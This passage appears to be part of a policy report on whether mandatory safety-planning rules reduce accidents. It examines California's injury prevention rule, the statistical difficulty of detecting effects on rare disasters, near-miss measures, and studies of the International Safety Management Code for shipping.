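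Citations directly prevent few injuries. In the sectors RAND studied, Cal-OSHA made about 2,500 inspections a year, and inspectors cited a specific failure in 5 per cent of them, or 125. At the 2010 injury rate of 3.7 per 100 workers, a 20 per cent fall prevents 0.74 injuries a year at a workplace with 100 workers and 0.22 at one with 30. Across 125 workplaces, that is 28 to 93 injuries a year. Insurance Journal reports that most estimates value preventing a work injury at $15,000 to $50,000, so a workplace with 100 workers would gain $11,000 to $37,000 a year. RAND did not estimate what a working program costs.

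Mendeloff and colleagues argue that the total is much larger, because thousands of employers probably comply without being cited and get the same benefit. But some of them would have trained their workers even without the rule, so the rule did not cause the benefit in those cases.

At workplaces that Cal-OSHA was visiting for the first time since 1991, inspectors found 0.36 violations per visit in 1993 and 0.40 in 2006. The rate should have fallen each year if employers were gradually learning of the rule or coming to fear it, and the mix of workplaces does not explain why it didn't. Employers cited for not having the required document were much less likely to be cited for it again. The rule seems to have changed the paperwork at inspected workplaces but had little effect on paperwork elsewhere.

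### Deaths and injuries across California

Reported injury rates fell faster in California than in the country as a whole after 1992, but the rule may not be the reason. The state cut workers' compensation benefits sharply in 1993, which gave workers less reason to report injuries. Its unemployment rate also rose more than any other state's between 1990 and 1993, and injury rates usually fall in a recession because firms hire fewer inexperienced workers.

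Mendeloff and colleagues therefore trusted death counts more, since employers can seldom hide deaths. In construction, which has the most deaths, they compared average fatality rates for 1986–90 and 1991–95. California's change was in the middle of the range for large states. Across all industries, in data that begin in 1992, California's rate rose relative to the rest of the country in the years just after the rule took effect and fell only after 1998. The construction figures are the better test because the all-industry data don't cover the years before the rule.

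Neither comparison rules out a modest effect. In the example of the 1,000 workplaces, the rule reduced harm by 2 per cent, which would be indistinguishable from the normal yearly variation in a state's death toll. But the figures make a large and rapid effect unlikely.

The researchers blamed the limited results mainly on inspectors who checked the written program and went no further. They suggested following the practice of British inspectors, who ask an employer how its own risk assessment allowed a hazard to arise. Len Welsh, who ran Cal-OSHA from 2003 to 2011, told Insurance Journal that the study could not show whether inspectors had done enough, because that would require reviewing individual inspection files. He also said the government could not be everywhere. Cal-OSHA had about 240 inspectors for 1.3 million businesses.

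### Comparisons between states

Several other states require safety programs. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has argued that the requirement works. It predicted that an employer that adopts a program could cut its injuries by as much as 35 per cent, and that a statewide mandate would cut injuries by 12 per cent. The two forecasts are consistent if about a third of injuries (12 ÷ 35) happen at employers that adopt a program only because the law requires it. On the same assumption, if the effect at each employer were 20 per cent, as at the California violators, a mandate would cut injuries statewide by about 7 per cent.

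*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates* (2014) tested OSHA's claim using data on construction injuries from 1982 to 2008. Its model compares each state with itself over time and adjusts for the business cycle, the long decline in injuries and changes in how readily employers report them. It still found that mandatory programs reduced injuries. The study covers construction, which RAND had to leave out. But states adopted their mandates in different years, so its estimate could be distorted in the same way as those for the state toxics programs.

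Earlier comparisons are less convincing. In 1998 OSHA reported that injury rates had fallen more in most states with a mandate than in states without one. Mendeloff and colleagues point out that OSHA counted California's decline as a success without mentioning the cut in workers' compensation. A study led by M. W. Smitha compared injury rates in states with and without mandates in a single year, so it could not separate the effect of a mandate from other differences between the states. The studies also disagreed about which states had a mandate, partly because some states had one in law but showed no sign of enforcing it.

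Reported injuries may also be a misleading measure. Mendeloff and co-authors found that in construction, the states with the lowest death rates reported the most non-fatal injuries, and vice versa. Employers in states with many reported injuries may just be recording them honestly. In 1998 the Republican chair of a Senate committee asked OSHA why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the highest injury rates in the country if safety programs worked so well. All three states also had some of the lowest death rates. By the same logic, Smitha's finding that states with mandates reported fewer injuries could mean that work there was more dangerous.

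A 2008 RAND review by Tom LaTourrette and Mendeloff covered studies of these kinds and evidence on voluntary programs. Firms admitted to OSHA's program for top performers had improved in the years before admission, but not afterwards. To qualify, they had to do far more than any mandate is likely to require, so their record is a poor guide to what a mandate would achieve. The review and the California study do not firmly establish how much a mandate reduces injuries.

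### Evidence from mines

Selective inspection is less of a problem in studies of American mines, because federal inspectors must visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, whatever its safety record. In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) used inspection records from 2003 to 2010 to examine which kinds of citation were followed by fewer injuries.

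Because no federal rule required mines to have a complete safety management system, Yorio and colleagues sorted existing mining rules by the part of such a system they resembled. For example, they counted rules that require a written plan for training, ventilation or roof support as planning. They treated citations for high negligence or reckless disregard as a sign of weak management commitment. They found no rule that required mines to involve their workers, so they could not test worker involvement, although Gunningham and Sinclair's research on Australian mines suggests it matters a great deal.

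More enforcement predicted a reduction in injuries of between almost nothing and 18 per cent, depending on the type of citation. The type seemed to matter more than the number of citations or the size of the fines. This supports RAND's finding that the type of citation matters, and it comes from mining, where inspectors visit every mine. But the mining study, too, measures the effect of enforcing rules, not the effect of having them.

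These effects are not unusually large or small for workplace enforcement. According to Yorio and colleagues, earlier studies of OSHA's inspections and penalties, most of which concerned fixed standards, found that injuries fell by between zero and about 24 per cent. RAND compared cited workplaces with others that had also been inspected, so the California result would be in addition to the effect of an ordinary inspection.

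### The federal proposal

OSHA began considering a national safety program rule in the late 1980s. Industry objected to its cost and vague language, and argued that regulators could not sensibly police management commitment and similar requirements. OSHA published voluntary guidelines instead and reserved the right to return to the subject. It drafted a mandatory rule in the late 1990s, and Congress held hearings on the draft in 1998 and 1999, but OSHA did not adopt it.

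Under President Obama, OSHA made a similar rule, called I2P2, its top priority for new standards. The RAND study was partly meant to inform that decision. By 2014 both OSHA and the federal mine safety agency had put such a rule back on their agendas. OSHA did not issue the rule, and in October 2016 it published another set of voluntary recommendations.

California extended its rule in July 2020 to give employees and their representatives the right to see their employer's written program. The employer must supply a copy within five business days of a request or keep the program somewhere on its network that workers routinely use. People who know the workplace can therefore check the program against what happens there, which Cal-OSHA's inspectors often did not do. The right does not cover inspection and training records, so workers cannot use it to demand proof that the employer did what it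 promised.

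## Can an effect on rare accidents be detected at all?

California's employers report many thousands of injuries a year, yet RAND could not establish how much the state's safety program rule reduced them. Planning laws for chemical plants, oil rigs, ships and pipelines are meant to prevent disasters that may happen only a few times in a decade. Unless a law prevents most of these disasters, accident counts alone will seldom show whether it works.

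### Twenty accidents against fourteen

Suppose an industry has two serious accidents a year on average, and a planning law cuts that rate by 30 per cent. Researchers who compare the ten years before the law with the ten years after should expect about 20 accidents in the first decade and 14 in the second.

Both numbers also vary by chance. If accidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, in which the variance equals the mean. The gap between the two decades then averages 6 accidents, with a standard deviation of √(20 + 14), or about 5.8. At the conventional 5 per cent level, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which here is about 11 accidents. The gap would be that large about 18 per cent of the time, and 17 per cent of the time the decade after the law would have at least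 as many accidents as the decade before.

If the counts were exactly 20 and 14, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a cut of 65 per cent to a rise of 39 per cent. A null result from a study this small is therefore not evidence that the law failed. A significant result would greatly exaggerate the law's effect. With 20 accidents in the first decade, the second would need nine or fewer for the fall to be significant, an apparent cut of at least 55 per cent when the true effect is 30 per cent.

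Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, give formulas for the number of events a comparison like this needs. For two periods of equal length and a two-sided test, one of them becomes

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*c*) ÷ (ln *c*)²

where *N* is the expected number of accidents before the law and *c* is the new accident rate as a share of the old one. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a common target. The table applies the formula to an industry with two accidents a year.

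| True cut in accidents | Accidents needed before the law | Years needed before the law |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1,490 | 750 |
| **20%** | 355 | 180 |
| **30%** | 150 | 75 |
| **50%** | 49 | 25 |
| **75%** | 20 | 10 |

Researchers would need the same number of years of records after the law. At this accident rate, detecting a 12 per cent cut, the effect OSHA predicted for state safety program mandates, would take about 500 years of records before the law and another 500 after it.

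Even 75 years is too long, because the industry would change in that time. Offshore oil companies have moved into deeper water and reservoirs with higher pressures and temperatures, and their equipment has become more complex. A change in the accident rate over several decades would reflect these developments as well as the law.

Adding a comparison group makes the estimate noisier. Suppose researchers compare the regulated industry with an unregulated one of the same size that has 20 accidents in each decade. The difference-in-differences estimate would then depend on four noisy counts instead of two, so the chance of detecting the 30 per cent cut would fall from 18 per cent to about 12 per cent. The number of pre-law accidents needed in each industry would rise from 150 to about 270.

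Better statistical tests help only a little. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, showed that the usual exact test misses real differences more often than necessary. With counts of 20 and 9, for example, it gives a probability of about 6 per cent, just short of significance. But the 18 per cent figure already comes from a less cautious test, and the main problem is that there are too few accidents.

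Medical researchers can solve this problem by following more people. For example, Gu and colleagues use a study of hormone treatment and heart disease, with 30 cases in about 54,000 person-years among women who took hormones and 60 in about 51,000 among women who did not. With counts that large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. A safety regulator cannot increase the number of refineries it studies. It could pool its records with other countries' records, but the National Academies committee found that planning rules for the same industry vary considerably between countries, so a pooled estimate would average the effects of different laws.

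### A record with no accidents

Some industries have had no disaster since their law took effect. With 95 per cent confidence, the highest disaster rate compatible with such a record is about 3 divided by the number of years or trials, a result known as the rule of three. If disasters happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3, so the upper bound on *r* is about 3/*T*.

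After ten years without an accident, the upper bound on an industry's accident rate is 0.3 a year, or about one accident every three years. Ruling out a rate above one per century would take 300 years without an accident. Counting each site separately does not lower this bound. An industry with 500 sites has 5,000 accident-free site-years after a decade, which gives an upper bound of 0.0006 accidents per site per year, or again 0.3 a year across all 500 sites.

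The statistician Hanley set out the rule in a 1983 paper, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Drug-safety guidance uses it to assign frequencies to side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some of them look more common than they are. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to industrial safety, where a firm may have had a serious leak that nobody recorded.

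A decade without a disaster can also be luck. If an industry used to average one disaster every five years, it has about a one in seven chance of a decade without any, even if nothing has changed. A disaster doesn't show that a law has failed, either. If the law halved the rate to one every ten years, the industry would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the next decade, compared with 86 per cent without the law.

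The National Academies committee warned regulators against both mistakes, and the American offshore oil industry illustrates the first. Many observers presumed that the rules for offshore drilling were working well, and in early 2010 President Obama said that technological advances had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later a well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The committee thought the rules' weaknesses had been apparent in principle but had not yet shown up in the accident data.

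### Obstacles other than small numbers

Governments often apply a safety rule to a whole industry on one date, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. A phased introduction, like that of the international shipping code, provides one for a few years. Researchers could also compare firms in other countries, but many of those already work under similar rules. Most offshore drilling contractors are international, and the National Academies committee cites a British-based firm that has had to run a safety management system at home for years. When the United States began to require one too, it was hard to tell whether the firm changed anything. Most firms had some system before any law required it, so the effect of a planning law is only the improvement on what they already did.

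Many rules are passed after a disaster, which makes before-and-after comparisons prone to severe regression to the mean. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and the legislature passes a planning law just after one. The decade before the law then contains at least one disaster. Even if the law does nothing, there is a 61 per cent chance that the next decade will contain none and the law will appear to have eliminated disasters.

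Researchers could leave out the disaster that prompted the law, much as RAND left out the year of each inspection. That works if a single accident prompted the law, but if a run of accidents did, leaving them all out would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

A disaster also changes other things that affect safety. The US government had proposed a safety management rule for offshore operators in 2006, but did not finalise it until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. It also created a new offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Companies that had seen the consequences of the blowout had their own reasons to take more care. If accidents have become rarer since, researchers cannot tell how much each of these changes contributed.

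Total losses are even less informative than the number of accidents, because a few events can account for most of them. Suppose 19 of the 20 accidents in a decade cost $2 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The largest accident makes up 96 per cent of the total. If the law prevented six of the ordinary accidents, total losses would fall by $12 million, or about 1 per cent. The result would depend on whether the largest accident happened a year before the law or a year after it. An analyst can avoid this by counting every accident equally or leaving out the extreme one, but the law usually exists to prevent extreme accidents.

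A new law may also change what firms have to report. Suppose an industry has 100 leaks a year and reports 60 of them. A planning law cuts leaks to 70, but its record-keeping duties lead firms to report 80 per cent of them, or 56. Reported leaks fall by only 7 per cent, although actual leaks fall by 30 per cent. Lowering the reporting threshold for trichloroethylene had a similar effect in Massachusetts. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting only events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and explosions, but those are the rarest.

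### Near misses and minor incidents

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, such as a gas leak that never ignited. Near misses are much more common than disasters. A regulator that recorded 50 a year would have the 150 it needs to detect a 30 per cent cut after three years, instead of the 75 years it would take counting only disasters.

Norway's offshore regulator has gone furthest with this idea. It collects reports of gas leaks, fires and losses of well control, weights them by a formula, and combines them into an index of major-accident risk. The National Academies committee reports that the index fell by about 50 per cent over a decade.

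A simplified example shows how such an index can work. Suppose the industry has 40 gas leaks a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a major accident, and 10 losses of well control, each with a 1 in 200 chance. The index is the expected number of major accidents, which is 40/1,000 + 10/200 = 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years. If the numbers of leaks and losses of well control both halve, the index halves too.

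The result depends entirely on the two probabilities, and only data on major accidents can show whether they are right. Detecting a true halving takes about 49 accidents before the change, and at 0.09 accidents a year, that many would take more than 500 years to occur. The committee said that major accidents were too rare for anyone to have verified the Norwegian estimate. It also said that, even if the estimate is right, it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, is due to the planning rules. An index like the simplified one would also miss the effect of a law that worked by stopping leaks from turning into explosions, because the number of leaks would stay the same.

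Near-miss counts also depend on people's willingness to report. The American offshore regulator has set up a voluntary, confidential reporting system, run by the government's transport statistics bureau. If workers come to trust it, reports will rise, and an evaluator could mistake the increase for growing danger when it may be a sign of better safety management.

Minor injuries are the easiest substitute measure to obtain and probably the worst. Suppose an oil platform has 100 minor incidents a year, of which 94 are slips and falls and 6 are gas leaks. A safety campaign halves the slips and falls to 47, while postponed maintenance raises the leaks to 9. Minor incidents have fallen by 44 per cent, but the risk of an explosion has risen by half. The National Academies committee thought that reducing ordinary workplace harms offshore might have little discernible effect on the risk of explosions,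 fires and capsizings, but that trends in frequent, less serious incidents may give some insight into catastrophic risk. Both can be true, because leaks share a cause with disasters and slips generally do not.

Minor and major harms have also moved in different directions in real data. In Mendeloff's construction figures, states with few deaths reported many injuries, so an evaluator who relied on injuries would have ranked the states the wrong way round.

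Firms can also improve a safety statistic while increasing the actual risk. The committee cites a 1998 study by Chinander, Kleindorfer and Kunreuther of plants that had to write risk management plans for hazardous chemicals. Some smaller firms moved chemicals off site to get below the threshold for regulation, and some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage. Official figures would have shown fewer plants with dangerous quantities.

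### Models, audits and expert opinion

Engineers can also estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they break the disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a plant has a serious leak once in ten years, the alarm fails 1 time in 50, and the gas ignites 1 time in 20. The chance of an explosion is 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000 a year. If a plan leads to better maintenance that halves the alarm's failure rate, the estimated risk also halves.

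This calculation assumes that the leak and the alarm failure are independent. If the same neglected maintenance causes both, so that the alarm fails in half of all leaks, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 400. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that disasters in complex systems typically happen when small failures combine unexpectedly and defeat the safety devices. Regulators adopt planning laws largely because they cannot foresee such combinations, so the models are least reliable for the accidents these laws are supposed to prevent.

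The National Academies committee lists several refinements. Bayesian methods, which update an initial estimate as evidence arrives, can combine near misses with data from similar facilities. Newer machine-learning methods look for warning patterns in sensor records, though oil and gas companies were still testing them in 2018. All of these could improve estimates of how dangerous a facility is, but an evaluator would still need to know how dangerous it would have been without the law.

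Audit findings are plentiful, but they measure only the first steps between a plan and its outcome. The committee quotes an older British study by Dawson and colleagues, who called the creation of safety structures within a company an "imperfect measure" that does not itself indicate better safety. Offshore workers call extensive paperwork with little relation to practice "pencil-whipping". Poor audit results can also mislead. Most of the American meat and poultry plants that inspectors reviewed had defective plans while Salmonella was falling. An audit can show that a law has failed at an early step, for instance because no firm did the analysis, but good audit results cannot show that the risk of disaster has fallen.

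Experts can consider all the evidence together, including facts that nobody has recorded. But the experts who know an industry best usually work for its companies or its regulator. Officials in Britain and Norway told the committee that close collaboration with offshore companies was essential to their planning rules, and they had built their agencies around that belief. Experts also learn little from experience when disasters are rare, because an inspector who wrongly approves a safety plan may retire before anything goes wrong. Expert opinion is more useful on narrower questions, such as whether a plan has overlooked a known hazard.

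The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* cautions against choosing measures just because data on them are easy to get. It says precursor data may be too weakly related to major accidents to serve as a basis for binding limits. It still recommends that regulators and industry jointly collect such data to monitor the effects of rules and help companies assess their own programs.

### The National Academies' judgement

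The committee concluded in 2018 that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research on them is lacking. It did not set out to assess how well planning laws work in general, and left that to future research. In its view, laws meant to prevent disasters are based on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes a catastrophe less likely, even if nobody can prove this from data.

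The committee found only a few estimates of the benefit of planning rules. Besides the Norwegian index, it cites insurance data reported by Coglianese and Lazer, which show that damage claims fell by 40 per cent in roughly the ten years after OSHA introduced its planning rule for major chemical plants. There is no comparison group, and a few explosions could account for most of the industry's losses. Coglianese and Lazer urged caution about attributing the fall to the rule.

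A National Academies committee knew of only one study that could support a causal link between planning laws and better outcomes, Bennear's study of toxic releases. The committee put her estimate at a reduction in releases of about 30 per cent compared with plants in states without such laws. Ramirez Harrington's results conflict with this finding, which concerns pollution that plants release all year round. The committee had no causal study of rare disasters.

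The committee had a stake in the findings. The federal pipeline regulator commissioned the report and paid for part of it. The regulator had relied on planning rules for nearly 20 years and had to defend them to Congress. Coglianese was a member of the committee, and Bennear briefed it and reviewed its draft. These connections are less worrying because the committee did not declare the rules a success.

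The committee also reported that the plants in Bennear's study no longer showed a statistically significant improvement after six years. It suggested that conditions may have changed or that the laws may become less effective over time. If planning laws against disasters lose their effect in the same way, waiting for more data would not help. Suppose the law in the first example cut accidents by 30 per cent for six years and then stopped working. It would have prevented 3.6 accidents in total, and a comparison of the two decades would detect the effect about 9 per cent of the time.

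## Did the International Safety Management Code reduce ship accidents?

Shipping has enough accidents for a statistical test. Knapp and Franses (2009), in *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, analysed 50,367 ship accidents between 1977 and 2007. They found fewer accidents after the International Safety Management Code took effect, but shipping was changing in many other ways at the same time.

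### What the Code requires, and from when

The Code grew out of accidents that investigators traced partly to managers on shore, such as the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Belgium, which killed 193 people. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the Code in 1993 and added it to the main treaty on safety at sea in 1994. It became binding in two steps.

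| Date | Ship types |
|---|---|
| **1 July 1998** | Passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, which carry loose dry cargo such as ore |
| **1 July 2002** | Container ships, general cargo ships and the other types covered |

Some countries had their own timetables. Norway applied the Code to passenger vessels from 1995, and Korea extended it to merchant ships on domestic routes between 2002 and 2004.

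Under the Code, a company must write a safety policy, name a person ashore to link its ships with top management, and define the master's authority. It must also provide qualified crews, plan shipboard operations and emergencies, maintain its ships, analyse accidents and audit its own system. A tanker company, for example, must write down how crew members should enter an empty cargo tank, where the air may be unbreathable, train them to follow that procedure and check that they do. The Code lets the company choose the procedure and sets no limit on accidents.

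Most flag states, the countries where ships are registered, leave the audits to private bodies known as recognised organisations, according to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024). The company receives one certificate for its management system, and each ship receives another. Inspectors in the ports a ship visits provide a last check. They see the ship only briefly but can detain it.

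### Casualties worldwide

Knapp and Franses built monthly series of casualties and looked for changes when treaties, amendments and inspection programmes began. They adjusted for freight earnings, the age and size of ships, detentions in port, the season, and the number of casualties in the previous two months. They estimated separate changes for the years between the Code's adoption and its entry into force, and for the years after that.

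In their paper, a "negative effect" means fewer casualties. When they write that most negative effects appear in rules on safety management and pollution, they mean that those rules did best. The table gives their results for the Code, compared with the years before its adoption and converted from logarithms to percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors, in brackets.

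| Casualties | Adopted but not yet in force | In force |
|---|---|---|
| **Very serious** (ship lost, deaths or severe pollution) | −16% (−25 to −6) | −21% (−36 to −3) |
| **Serious** | −19% (−28 to −7) | −21% (−38 to 0) |
| **Less serious** | −5% (−15 to +6) | −30% (−49 to −5) |

Casualties at all three levels of severity were lower once the Code was in force, but most of the fall in serious and very serious casualties came before it applied to any company. Companies needed certificates from the first day, so many must have started work early, which may have prevented some accidents. But Knapp and Franses cite the Code as a classic example of a rule that matters only once it is in force. If they are right, something else caused the early fall, and the Code cut very serious casualties by only about 6 per cent and serious ones by about 3 per cent. The timing fits much better for less serious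 casualties, which fell by about a further 26 per cent once the Code was in force.

The results by ship type are weaker. Casualties fell by 32 per cent among bulk carriers and 11 per cent among general cargo ships, both significant only at the 10 per cent level. Knapp and Franses conclude that the Code helped mainly these two types, but they estimate larger, though less precise, falls for tankers (14 per cent) and container ships (15 per cent) than for general cargo ships. The data therefore do not show that the Code worked for only some ship types.

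The figure for bulk carriers has another problem, because new rules on lifeboats and fire testing came into force on 1 July 1998, the same day as the Code. If the indicators for both sets of rules start in the same month, a regression cannot separate their effects. Knapp and Franses report a 32 per cent fall for the Code and a 33 per cent rise for the other rules, so they must have dated one of them differently, but they do not explain how. Together, the two estimates amount to a fall of about 10 per cent.

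Knapp and Franses's results for other rules also call for caution. Their 29 models produced 87 statistically significant estimates of a rule's effect, of which 45 showed a fall in casualties or pollution and 42 showed a rise. Safety rules are very unlikely to have caused that many increases. Knapp and Franses suggest that legislators act after disasters, so a rule may take effect while casualties are still high. But if the method can wrongly link rules to higher casualties, it can also make a useless rule look effective.

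In Knapp and Franses's model, the Code's effect also builds up over time, because each month's casualties depend partly on those of the previous two. Their formula for the total effect gives eventual falls of 37 per cent for very serious casualties and 56 per cent for serious ones, which is hard to believe of a requirement to run a management system. The errors in these models also remain correlated from month to month. Knapp and Franses correct their standard errors for this, but the correlation can also bias the estimates when a model uses past casualties to predict present ones.

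They did not use the Code's two starting dates to make a direct comparison. For four years the Code applied to bulk carriers, tankers and passenger ships but not to container and general cargo ships, so a difference-in-differences analysis was possible. Casualties among general cargo ships were already 8 per cent lower between the Code's adoption and July 2002, compared with 11 per cent lower afterwards. This suggests that the ships that had to comply last were improving before they had to. Their owners may have been preparing, or the whole industry may have been getting safer.

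### Greek accidents and the trouble with shares

Some researchers have looked only at accidents caused by human error, which the Code is meant to prevent. *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) describes a 2010 study by Tzannatos of 268 cases involving Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006. It reports that Tzannatos attributed 57.1 per cent of the accidents to human error and found that human-caused accidents fell by 12.2 per cent after the Code.

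If the reduction is in the share of accidents blamed on people, it is weak evidence that accidents became rarer. That share can fall because the Code worked or because accidents with other causes became more common, and it can stay the same even if the Code worked very well. Three possible outcomes for a fleet of constant size that had 100 accidents before the Code illustrate this.

| | Human error | Other causes | Share due to human error |
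|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the Code** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **Fewer human errors** | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| **More engine failures** | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| **All accidents halve** | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The share of accidents caused by human error falls to 50 per cent both when human errors become rarer and when engine failures become more common. The Code prevented 20 accidents in the first case and none in the second. In the last row, better management prevented half of all accidents, including engine failures, and the share did not change. An accident rate, by contrast, is the number of accidents divided by the number of ships or voyages.

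The Greek results also depend on the period and waters studied. In a 2013 study that Mok and colleagues also describe, Kokotos examined accidents off the Greek coast from 1995 to 2011. He found a significant reduction in human-caused accidents but concluded that the Code had not worked satisfactorily.

### The Korean merchant fleet

Mok and colleagues divided 32 years of Korean government records into four eight-year periods. Only the first, from 1989 to 1996, ended before the Code took effect. They call the second a transition period because the Code began to apply to Korean ships at different dates between 1998 and 2004.

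| | 1989–96 | 1997–2004 | 2005–12 | 2013–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average accidents a year, weighted** | 143.1 | 132.5 | 123.8 | 126.9 |

The average fell by 11 per cent between the first period and the last. Mok and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the periods and concluded that the fleet had not improved. But in their figures, if the yearly numbers are independent, the gap between the first and last periods is about four times its standard error, which would normally count as strong evidence of a fall. An earlier Korean study by Noh and Kim found a 12.1 per cent decrease among ships under the Code in the first seven years.

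Mok and colleagues also compared merchant ships with Korean fishing boats, which the Code does not cover. Merchant ships did better, and the difference was highly statistically significant. But before testing it, Mok and colleagues sorted the years in each period from most accidents to fewest, then paired the worst year in one period with the worst in the other, and so on down to the best. This removes much of the normal variation between years, so the result looks more certain than it is. Fishing was also going through its own economic changes, and with only one period before the Code, it is impossible to check whether the two fleets had similar accident trends before it took effect.

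A third test compared Korean merchant ships with the world's merchant fleet. Between 1997–2004 and 2013–20, Korean accidents rose by 57 per cent while the world total fell by 34 per cent. Both fleets were under the Code, so it cannot explain the difference. The Korean records include less serious accidents, which the world figures leave out and which rose by 58 per cent between the last two periods alone. Without them, the Korean trend is stable or downward too. The weighted figures used in the first test show a 4 per cent fall in Korean accidents between 1997–2004 and 2013–20, instead of a 57 per cent rise.

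The rise in minor accidents may even be partly a matter of better reporting, since the Code obliges companies to report and analyse them.

### Injuries and groundings in Norway

Between 2000 and 2014, personal injuries on passenger ships in Norwegian waters fell considerably, while ship accidents rose. *One size fits all?* (2016) cites Norwegian Maritime Authority records of 2,704 injuries and 938 ship accidents over this period. The rates per 1,000 vessels changed in the same way, so a change in the size of the fleet does not explain the trends.

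Injuries and ship accidents have little in common. Injuries, which count only if they cause at least 72 hours of sick leave, typically happen during loading, cooking, mooring or maintenance. Only 15 happened on the bridge during navigation. Ship accidents are mostly groundings, fires and collisions with quays and bridges, often after a technical fault or because the navigator was inattentive or asleep. A regulator who judged the Code only by injuries would have missed the growing number of groundings.

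The researchers interviewed 47 regulators, managers and crew members. They suggest that written procedures work for jobs that a crew has time to plan, such as maintenance, but can get in the way of navigation. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers drew the link themselves and did not ask interviewees to compare the two kinds of accident. The figures also begin after Norway had applied the Code, so they cannot show whether either trend changed when Norway applied it.

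Commercial pressure, rather than the Code, could account for much of the rise in ship accidents. Norwegian counties award ferry routes by competitive tender, and the law favours the cheapest bid if other things are equal. Most counties also fine operators when a vessel runs late. These fines give late captains a reason to sail faster in bad conditions, but should have little effect on personal injuries such as kitchen burns. The researchers also considered automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting, but thought the gap between the trends in ship accidents and personal injuries was too large for these to explain fully.

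### Freight markets, younger ships and port inspections

Accidents go up when shipping is profitable. In Knapp and Franses's model, a halving of freight earnings is associated with about 10 per cent fewer very serious casualties overall and about 24 per cent fewer casualties of any kind among bulk carriers. The effect of a slump could therefore easily be mistaken for the effect of a safety rule. Knapp and Franses adjust for earnings, so freight markets probably do not explain their result, unless the adjustment misses part of the effect. The Korean comparison of periods and the Norwegian figures are not adjusted for earnings.

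Newer ships also have fewer accidents. In the same model, serious and very serious casualties fall by about 3.5 per cent for each year that the average age of ships drops. A drop of six or seven years would match the Code's whole estimated effect on very serious casualties. Knapp and Franses adjust for age, but they appear to measure the age of the ships that had accidents. If owners scrap old ships, fewer are left to have accidents, but the average age of those that do may hardly change, so the adjustment would miss much of the benefit of scrapping.

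Fleet renewal is an especially likely explanation for the fall in ship losses. The world lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023. A report by Lloyd's List Intelligence, which Mok and colleagues cite, put losses at 132 in 2012 and 58 in 2020, but found that the number of incidents per ship had barely changed. The insurer Allianz counted 6 per cent more serious casualties in 2023 than in 2014. If ships have about as many accidents as before but sink less often, the most likely reason is that they are better built. Safety management may also have improved how crews respond to a fire or a flood, but the Code took effect in 1998 and 2002, so it is not an obvious cause of a steep fall after 2012.

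The effect of port inspections is harder to separate from that of the Code. Countries in Latin America began coordinated inspections in 1992, and countries in Asia and the Pacific began in January 1994, the same month that the United States stepped up its own. Agreements for the Caribbean, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean followed by 1999. Inspections therefore spread around the world while casualties were already falling, before the Code was in force. Knapp and Franses represent all of these agreements by a single indicator that starts in 1982, when the first agreement began in Europe. They also include the number of ships detained, for the programmes and years with data. Any effect of inspections that these two measures miss could be included in the estimated effect of the Code.

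The estimated effects of inspections are small or odd. Doubling detentions was associated with about 3 per cent fewer very serious casualties, but this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. After 1982 bulk carriers had 34 per cent more casualties, which inspections are unlikely to have caused. Inspectors also detain more ships when the fleet is in worse condition, which can hide a benefit of inspections. Private inspections that the chemical industry began in January 1994 were associated with 29 per cent fewer tanker casualties, twice the estimate for the Code. But the Asian and American programmes started in the same month, so they may explain part of the difference.

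The Code probably did reduce accidents somewhat. Accidents at every level of severity were less common after it took effect, and the timing of the decline in less serious ones matches its introduction. For the worst accidents, the 21 per cent in Knapp and Franses's model is more likely to overstate the Code's effect than to understate it, because three-quarters of the fall came before the Code took effect and port inspections were spreading at the time. Since 1998, however, inspections have not been an entirely separate explanation, because port inspectors have helped to enforce the Code.

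### Where the Code fails

Accident investigations show which parts of a safety management system had broken down. Batalden and Sydnes (2013), in *Maritime safety and the ISM code*, read 85 reports that British investigators published between July 2002 and July 2010, covering 94 cases. They left out reports only about passenger vessels, fishing vessels or pleasure craft. They assigned 478 causes to the sections of the Code that should have dealt with them.

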